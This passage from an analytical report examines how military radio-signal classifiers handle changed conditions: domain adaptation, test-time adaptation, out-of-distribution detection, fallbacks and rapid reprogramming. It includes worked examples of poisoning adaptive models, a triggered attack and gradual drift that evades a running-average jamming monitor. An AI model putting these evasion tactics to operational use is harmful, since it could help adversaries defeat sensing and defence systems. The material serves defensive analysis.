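| Mild fading, no direct path | Severe fading, direct path | 49.8% | 52.1% |

Adaptation helped in every case, but networks trained on mildly faded signals did better without it than networks trained on signals with only noise and then adapted. Developers could have used the same simulator to produce the mild fading before a war. The advantage may be smaller on real signals, because all the signals were simulated and the training and test distortions were related.

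The averages include very noisy signals that no method classified well. On signals at 0 dB or above, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.3% to 78.7% for a model trained with mild fading and tested with severe fading and no direct path. It therefore seems best to broaden the source data first and adapt afterwards.

The study also shows that a small feature distance between domains doesn't guarantee high accuracy after adaptation. When the network used one description of the signal at a time, autocorrelation gave the smallest distance, less than a fifth of that for IQ samples. But accuracy after adaptation was 38.5% with autocorrelation and 42.8% with IQ samples. Autocorrelation is more stable between domains partly because it discards detail that a classifier needs.

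### Learning from a few labelled examples

If analysts can label even a few target signals, developers can fine-tune the network on them, as Joly and colleagues did with their testbed recordings.

But a small sample can be misleading. If a classifier gets 30% of 70 labelled signals wrong, the standard error of that estimate is about 5.5 percentage points. Source data is plentiful but comes from the wrong conditions. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a weighted combination of the two error rates:

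α ε_T + (1 − α) ε_S

The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only source data, to 1, which uses only target data. The combined error can differ from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ*). If ½ d + λ* is 0.2, the difference is at most 10 percentage points with α at 0.5 and 2 percentage points with α at 0.9. A higher α lowers this limit but relies more on the small target sample, so the best value depends on the distance between the domains and the number of labels.

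#### Meta-learning

For meta-learning, developers create many small practice tasks before deployment, each with its own conditions, and divide each task's examples into a support set for learning and a query set for testing. The best-known method, MAML, repeats two steps:

θᵢ = θ − a × gradient of the support loss on task i

θ ← θ − b × gradient of the total query loss of all the θᵢ

The first step briefly fine-tunes the weights θ on each task. The second changes the original weights so that this fine-tuning would have worked better. The constants a and b control the size of the updates. After many rounds, θ is a good starting point for learning a new task, though it may not be the best set of weights for any one task. This works only if the practice tasks resemble the conditions the network will meet.

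#### Combining adaptation with adversarial training

In November 2025, *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* combined meta-learning, alignment and adversarial training. Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to the training data and minimizes

λ × loss on clean signals + (1 − λ) × loss on perturbed signals

where λ is between 0 and 1. The researchers trained modulation classifiers on RadioML 2016 and tested them on RadioML 2018, using the seven modulations they took from both datasets. The test signals also carried adversarial perturbations. These are the error rates, with ten labels per modulation where the network adapted:

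| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning with perturbed signals | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

Most of the improvement came before deployment, from meta-learning, which used no target data and cut the error rate by 26 points compared with training on clean signals. Fine-tuning then removed about eight more points and alignment another six, but the final network was still wrong on 39% of signals. The study has no in-domain reference, so it is unknown how much of the lost accuracy these methods recovered. It also lacks scores on unperturbed target signals, so the error caused by the change of dataset can't be separated from the error caused by the attack.

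The test attacks were only partly new, although the paper describes them as completely unseen. The researchers paired five attack methods with 11 stand-in networks, trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other five, so each method appeared in at least six of the training pairs. The test shows that the defence works for new combinations of attack method and network, but a new attack method could do more damage.

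The method's most useful advantage may be that it needs few labels. With five labelled signals per modulation, the full method reached roughly the same accuracy as ordinary training and fine-tuning did with 57. Across seven modulations, the totals were 35 and 399. Training before deployment took roughly ten minutes, and the final adaptation took about half a second.

The labels are supposed to come from pilot signals, known sequences that a cooperating sender transmits so the receiver can adjust to the link. This would suit a military's own radios, but an enemy drone will not cooperate, so analysts at the listening post would have to identify 35 jammed signals by hand.

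Using so few labels also gives each one more influence. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can alter a limited number of the examples used for adaptation, or their labels. An opponent might do this by transmitting signals designed to confuse the analysts. If the network has five labels for a modulation in the target domain, one false label is 20% of them, compared with less than 2% if it has 57.

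### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the signals it receives, usually without labels or the original training data. The simplest version updates only the normalization layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. If a new receiver doubles a feature's values, recalculating the average and standard deviation from recent signals cancels the doubling.

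Another approach is to make the model more confident. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, training minimizes the entropy of its output:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

If a model gives a signal a 60% chance of being QPSK and a 40% chance of being 8APSK, the entropy of its prediction is 0.67, using natural logarithms. Raising the QPSK probability to 95% reduces the entropy to 0.20, but if the signal is really 8APSK, the model has only become more confident in a wrong answer. A model can even reach zero entropy by giving every signal a 100% chance of being QPSK. Self-training carries a similar risk because it treats the model's own answers as labels.

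Pilot signals avoid this problem because the receiver already has a copy of what was sent. *Geometric Inductive Biases for Semi-Supervised Equalization* (2026) uses them to train an equalizer, which reverses the distortion that a signal picks up in transit. It retrains the equalizer for each block of data because the distortion may have changed. Each block takes 5,000 training steps, a computational load that the paper describes as heavy for real-time use. At one millisecond per step, for example, each block would take five seconds.

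#### How an opponent could mislead the model

Adapting during use gives an opponent a new way to attack, since anyone with a transmitter can add to the data that the model learns from. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) observes that these methods treat their input as trustworthy by default. Earlier attacks reduced overall accuracy or made the model misclassify a whole class, and either may be noticeable. The paper proposes a stealthier attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs with a particular trigger and otherwise behave almost normally. A military version might leave a classifier working well except when a certain type of drone transmits.

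An attacker may need very few signals to degrade a model that adapts to new conditions. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which a small share of malicious inputs substantially reduced a model's accuracy on standard benchmarks. One of these attacks used a stand-in for the target model and worked against several adaptation methods.

A few hostile inputs can do a lot of damage through normalization. Suppose one feature of genuine signals has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An opponent adds five signals with a value of 20 to every 95 genuine ones. The average rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. Normalization then squeezes the genuine signals into less than a quarter of their usual range, so the classifier may confuse classes that used to be far apart. A real attack would be harder, because the opponent has to know or guess which signals produce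 extreme features, and the path to the receiver distorts those signals.

An opponent could avoid detection by changing conditions gradually. Suppose a jamming monitor raises an alarm when received power is more than 3 dB above its running average, then moves the average 10% of the way towards each new reading. A jammer that suddenly adds 20 dB sets off the alarm immediately. If its operator raises the received power by 0.25 dB per reading, the average lags by about 2.5 dB, which is too little to set off the alarm. After 80 readings, the power has risen by the same 20 dB.

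A monitor with a fixed average would have raised an alarm at the thirteenth reading. Running a frozen copy of the model beside the adapting one can likewise expose slow manipulation, because the two will increasingly disagree. But they will also disagree after a harmless change, such as a move to a noisier site, so someone has to find out why the conditions changed before deciding which model to trust.

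## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and updating models in the field

Adapting a model takes time, and the old model keeps producing answers in the meantime. A system can treat those answers as unreliable if it detects unfamiliar conditions. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags inputs that score above a threshold.

### Why high confidence is weak evidence

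The cheapest score is the classifier's own confidence. Its last layer gives each class k a value z_k, and the softmax function turns these values into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the listening post's classifier scores a signal 10 for BPSK, 4 for QPSK and 3 for 16-QAM. Softmax converts these scores to 99.7% confidence in BPSK. An unfamiliar signal with scores of 3, −3 and −4 gets the same 99.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. High confidence means that one known class fits much better than the others, but even that class may fit badly.

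Distribution shift can also raise confidence directly. The network computes its confidence from one value per class, each a weighted sum of its features, so a shift that makes every feature five times larger makes the values about five times larger too. Values of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%, while 10, 5 and 0 give 99%.

*Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) instead uses the energy score, −log Σ exp(z_k), which tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs. It is about −10 for the first signal and −3 for the unfamiliar one. But making an input's features five times larger lowers its score from −2.4 to −10, which makes the input look more familiar. Unfamiliar inputs often produce spikes in the features, so one remedy is to clip very large values before calculating the score.

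One study trained a network on signals from three mobile-network base stations in Salt Lake City and used a fourth station as the unknown. With the threshold set for a 95% true-positive rate, one detector's false-positive rate was 13% on the unknown station's signals from one day and 57% on those from another. Because the station was the same on both days, a good result against an unknown transmitter on one day is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on another.

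Choosing a detector's settings is also difficult without examples of the unknown. When the team tuned one detector on the unknown station's second-day signals, its false-positive rate on the first-day signals was 99.5%. The team then hid some known classes, trained networks on the rest, and chose the settings that best flagged the hidden classes. This method needed no unknown signals and cut the false-positive rate to 17%. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), a study of other kinds of data, puts a fifth of its unknown-class samples in the validation set, but a unit facing a new jammer would not have such samples.

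### Distances from known signals

Another kind of score measures how far an input's features are from those of known signals. The simplest version averages the training features for each class and takes the distance to the nearest average. Another averages the distances to the ten most similar stored examples.

*IriSig-Spoof* compares scores for detecting unfamiliar transmitters, using signals from the 66 Iridium communication satellites. The researchers trained a network on four days of genuine signals, then tested it on a fifth day's signals and on false ones from a ground transmitter absent from the training data. They set each score's threshold to flag 5% of genuine validation signals. Distance to the nearest class average caught 85.8% of the false signals, a softmax score 83.3%, and distance to stored examples 74.0%. Each score flagged about 5.5% of the genuine test signals. Softmax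 confidence can evidently work well when the unknown transmitter differs enough from the known ones.

The receiver collected about 160,000 genuine messages a day, so a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would produce nearly 9,000 false alarms daily. A rate of 1% would still produce about 1,600, and at that rate the best score detected only 52% to 59% of false signals, depending on where the transmitter stood.

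The network trained only on genuine signals caught 85% to 87% of false signals in all eight settings. Detectors trained on examples of spoofing were less predictable, and some trained in only one or two settings ranked false signals in new settings as more genuine than the real ones. The network's consistency across locations is encouraging, but all the false signals came from one device, so the test doesn't show how well it would detect other attackers.

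### Allowing the answer "unknown"

*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines open-set recognition as correctly labeling inputs from known classes and labeling inputs from classes absent from the training data as "unknown". OpenMax, a widely used method, compares the model's output for an input with the typical outputs for each known class and moves some of the score to an extra "unknown" class if the match is poor.

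A classifier can also learn to answer "unknown". *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) describes a language model that picks a signal's modulation from a list of candidates. In training, the list sometimes omits the correct modulation, so the right answer is "unknown" even though the signal is familiar. On a measure that combines recognition and rejection, this method scored an average of 6.67 points higher than the best of 18 other methods.

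Distribution shift weakens these methods too. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, trained networks to recognize 37 WiFi transmitters and reject 77 others, then moved them to a different receiver. Each method could use 20 labelled signals per known transmitter from the new receiver. The last two columns use thresholds that accept 90% of known signals:

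| Method | Known transmitters identified, new receiver | Unknowns accepted, original receiver | Unknowns accepted, new receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 77% | 26% | 76% |
| Adversarial alignment with a distance test | 90% | 21% | 30% |
| Autoencoder with a distance test | 84% | 3% | 10% |
| The team's method | 91% | 3% | 5% |

Adversarial alignment identified known transmitters almost as well as the team's method but mistook six times as many unknown transmitters for known ones. Alignment can pull unknown signals towards known classes. A unit that adapts its classifier therefore has to retest whether the classifier rejects unknown signals.

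The table's results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the 90% thresholds using test signals from the new receiver. With a stricter threshold set using only signals from the original receiver, their method accepted 0.75% of unknown signals, but this threshold rejects about 20% of known signals even on the original receiver.

Public results for unknown radars and jammers are much more limited. White and colleagues have so far tested their radar fingerprints only on the 12 transmitters in the training data.

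Much of the work also assumes labelled recordings of the known transmitters. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors trained without labels. When transmitters sent different messages, as they do in real use, plotting the samples as a constellation raised ROC-AUC by up to 20 percentage points over raw IQ samples. The problem of varying messages does not appear in datasets where every transmitter repeats the same one.

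### What a flag does not explain

A flag only shows that an input is unusual. The signal may be new but readable, jamming may have drowned it out, or a faulty receiver may be producing bad data. Software can check whether samples are still arriving and whether received power has jumped before attributing the problem to the model. Concept shift may raise no flag because the inputs still look familiar.

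Friendly forces can also trigger flags for unfamiliar signals. Bronk (2025), in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, warns about future jammers that generate new signals during a mission. Allied aircraft would not recognize those signals and might treat them as hostile.

An opponent also has a reason to cause false alarms. Suppose a drone hits its target on 80% of flights in familiar conditions and 20% in unfamiliar ones, while a crude fallback hits on 40% in both. A perfect detector that switches to the fallback raises the hit rate in unfamiliar conditions from 20% to 40%. But an opponent who can trigger false alarms at will can lower the hit rate in familiar conditions from 80% to 40%.

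Triggering the detector on purpose, to force the system into its fallback, is probably easier for an opponent than deceiving the classifier, though this is inferred from incentives rather than measured. A deceptive signal has to resemble a particular class, whereas almost any odd signal is unlike the training data. The system can require a flag to persist or wait for a second sensor to disagree, but either rule gives a real attack more time to work. A better fallback may be the best protection because it limits what the opponent gains.

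### Fallbacks and their costs

#### Cross-checks between sensors

If two monitors each have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent, acting only when both raise an alarm gives a recall of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Acting when either raises an alarm gives 99% and 9.75%. Two satellite receivers would not achieve these rates, because one jammer can mislead both. Pairing a satellite receiver with an inertial sensor comes closer, but adds weight and uses more power. The check can also take minutes, because it cannot detect a slow spoofer until the false movement exceeds the inertial sensor's drift.

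F-35s identify radars by comparing their signals with a stored library. Bronk reports that shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American F-35s did not always recognize Russian air defences, which were using wartime reserve modes that NATO had not recorded. In one case, other intelligence had already located and identified the missile battery, so the crews were not in direct danger and analysts could label the new signal by matching it to the known site. Analysts could not have cross-checked the signal this way if the battery had been somewhere nobody had looked.

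#### Simple physical rules

Rules such as the untrained jamming detector in the 5G study need no examples of a new attack, and many take almost no time to run. If a drone's top speed is 40 metres per second, a rule can immediately reject a satellite position that jumps 250 km. It will miss a spoofer who shifts the position by half a metre per second, which adds up to 300 metres in ten minutes. A tighter rule would catch the slow shift sooner but would also reject more genuine, noisy positions. Rules also do less than the models they replace. The speed rule cannot supply a replacement for a position it rejects, and a rule this simple cannot recognize a tank.

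#### Handing over to a person

Krasnov and colleagues say a flag can be used to trigger human review, but review takes attention and causes delay. Reviewing the 9,000 daily false alarms in the Iridium example would take about 74 hours at 30 seconds each. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres while its operator spends ten seconds working out what has gone wrong.

Jamming can cut the link to the operator just when the drone needs help. Suppose the model is unreliable 10% of the time and the link is down 10% of the time. The two coincide 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same jammer causes both, and at 10% an operator can never help. The drone therefore needs a default action that doesn't depend on the link. Circling for ten minutes uses a third of a 30-minute battery, returning abandons the mission, and continuing risks relying on a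 model that was correctly flagged as unreliable.

### Reprogramming electronic-warfare systems

Fallbacks allow time to repair the model. This means repeatedly recording new signals, labeling them, retraining the model, testing it, and distributing the result. Air forces already use a similar cycle, called reprogramming, for electronic-warfare equipment. It produces a mission data file, a catalogue of known threats and the responses to them.

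Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes the American process. Aircraft record signals in flight, and after they land, the data go to reprogramming centres in the United States. Engineers there work out what has changed and whether it matters, then revise the file and send it back. Crews historically received new files once or twice a year.

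Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing had been updating F-15s and B-52s every three months and had set a goal of three hours. By mid-2024, according to Breaking Defense, the wing's commander said that more than half of its roughly 70 systems met that goal. The claim followed an internal exercise, and the three hours began when the wing received intelligence on a threat, so they exclude the time needed to notice the signal and send it home.

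According to Bronk, operators can change the signals of many Russian and Chinese radars over a USB connection. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) concludes that reprogramming must take seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats. Updates for the F-35 seem to have been slower. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites an October 2024 Navy statement that a squadron had halved the time for Marine Corps F-35 files, saving days, which means the files still took days.

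Speeding up one stage of an update doesn't shorten the others. Bronk reports that AI tools made the Royal Air Force's analysis of large datasets from one aircraft type more than 21,000% faster, or over 200 times. If analysis took ten days and the other stages took four, making analysis 200 times faster would cut the total from 14 days to just over four. Rules can cause further delay. Karen Haigh, a specialist in AI for electronic warfare, told JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) that permission to share data is harder to get than the technology.

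The loop also depends on links that an opponent will attack. The listening post records two million IQ samples a second, each stored as two 16-bit numbers, so one minute of recording takes up 480 megabytes. Sending it over a link that jamming has slowed to 0.5 megabits per second takes more than two hours.

Equipment that learns on board would avoid the journey, but in 2024 the wing's commander thought such equipment was still a few years away from making decisions. One aircraft may also receive too few examples of a new signal to learn from. Retraining a neural network usually takes many labelled examples, while a single well-identified signal can be enough to add an entry to a catalogue.

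### Ukraine's battlefield data

The largest reported collections of wartime training data consist of drone video, not radio signals. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, January 2026) describes the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and test their models. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March Ukraine opened a portal to allied governments and companies, with more than two million hours of footage and over five terabytes added daily.

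Ukraine has a platform called Avengers AI Labs. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Britain became the platform's first foreign partner in August. According to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026), up to 12 British companies can train models there, but the data cannot leave the platform. This protects the recordings but makes it harder for the companies to combine them with their own.

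The often-quoted 500,000 hours of drone footage come from Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company. *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (Hubina, 2026) reports that the company has added the footage to a library for government and commercial customers. TechRadar's *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* describes the hope that real footage will train models better than synthetic data. Neither account compares a model's performance before and after training on the footage, so they show that the data are available but not how much they help.

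Hours of video are a poor measure of training data. At 25 frames a second, the five million frames on the Avengers platform would fill only 56 hours, but if they were chosen from many different flights, they could be more useful than thousands of hours of near-identical pictures. The footage may also lack the most important moments, because if jamming cuts a drone's video link and the drone crashes, the ground station's recording ends before the conditions that caused the loss.

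Russia is doing something similar. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the defence ministry's claim that more than 40 organizations have joined its combat-data platform. Each side may therefore be updating its models against an opponent that is doing the same.

#### Federated and synthetic training

Federated learning can reduce the load on a weak link because units send model updates instead of recordings. An update for a network with ten million four-byte weights is 40 megabytes, which takes about 11 minutes to send at 0.5 megabits per second, compared with two hours for a one-minute recording of IQ samples. But training usually takes many rounds, each unit still has to label its own recordings, and one compromised unit can send a harmful update to everyone.

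Synthetic data can supplement a small number of recordings. Once analysts have identified a new jammer's waveform, they can simulate it overnight at other powers, distances and frequencies. The simulated examples are correctly labelled, but they reproduce any mistake the analysts made about how the jammer works.

### Speed against testing

The case for fast updating is that no design can anticipate every jammer, so the side that learns faster will win. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a specialized model is right 90% of the time when it is current and 40% after the opponent changes tactics. If the opponent changes every T days and each update takes u days, with u less than T, its average accuracy is

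90% − 50% × u / T

A robust model that is right 80% of the time, whatever the opponent does, outperforms the specialized model whenever the update delay is more than a fifth of the time between the opponent's changes in tactics. If the opponent changes tactics monthly, the specialized model is right 78% of the time with a seven-day delay and almost 90% with a three-hour delay. The delay starts when the opponent changes tactics, so it includes the time before anyone notices. A day of unnoticed failure adds 24 hours to it, while cutting the Air Force's three-hour update to one hour would save only two.

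The calculation also assumes that every update works. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, ten updates have a 40% chance of introducing at least one, and fast distribution puts that fault in the whole fleet at once. Thorough testing is hard to fit into three hours. Bounding the failure rate at 5% requires tests in 59 environments, which take nearly ten hours on a real receiver at ten minutes each. Replaying recordings through software is much faster but does not test the receiver's hardware.

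One compromise is to do most of the testing beforehand. Space Daily's *New combat POD System wakes up with software updates during test* describes a jamming pod called Angry Kitten that programmers updated overnight during a two-week trial. They could work that fast partly because several organizations had spent many months evaluating its jamming techniques against threats with known signals. A new technique against an unknown signal would not have had that preparation.

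Another option is to send an update to a few systems first, keep the old version ready, and test the update against old jammers as well as the new one. The first units carry more of the risk, and the rest wait longer for the update. The delay seems acceptable when the old model still works tolerably, but less so when it has failed completely and the fallback is poor.

Steier and colleagues found that the age of data matters as well as their quality, and that the need for recent data limits how much is available for training. If tactics change every month, a unit may have only a few weeks of useful recordings, so its newest model may be up to date but poorly trained. Discarding all older data is also risky, because an opponent can bring back an old jammer.

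Ukraine's archive also reflects one war, with its own terrain, vehicles and jamming. Such data may not suit the Pacific, since Project Maven was reportedly less accurate in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. A force could keep separate versions of a model for different theatres and test each update on recordings from all of them, but it would have no wartime recordings from theatres where war has not begun.
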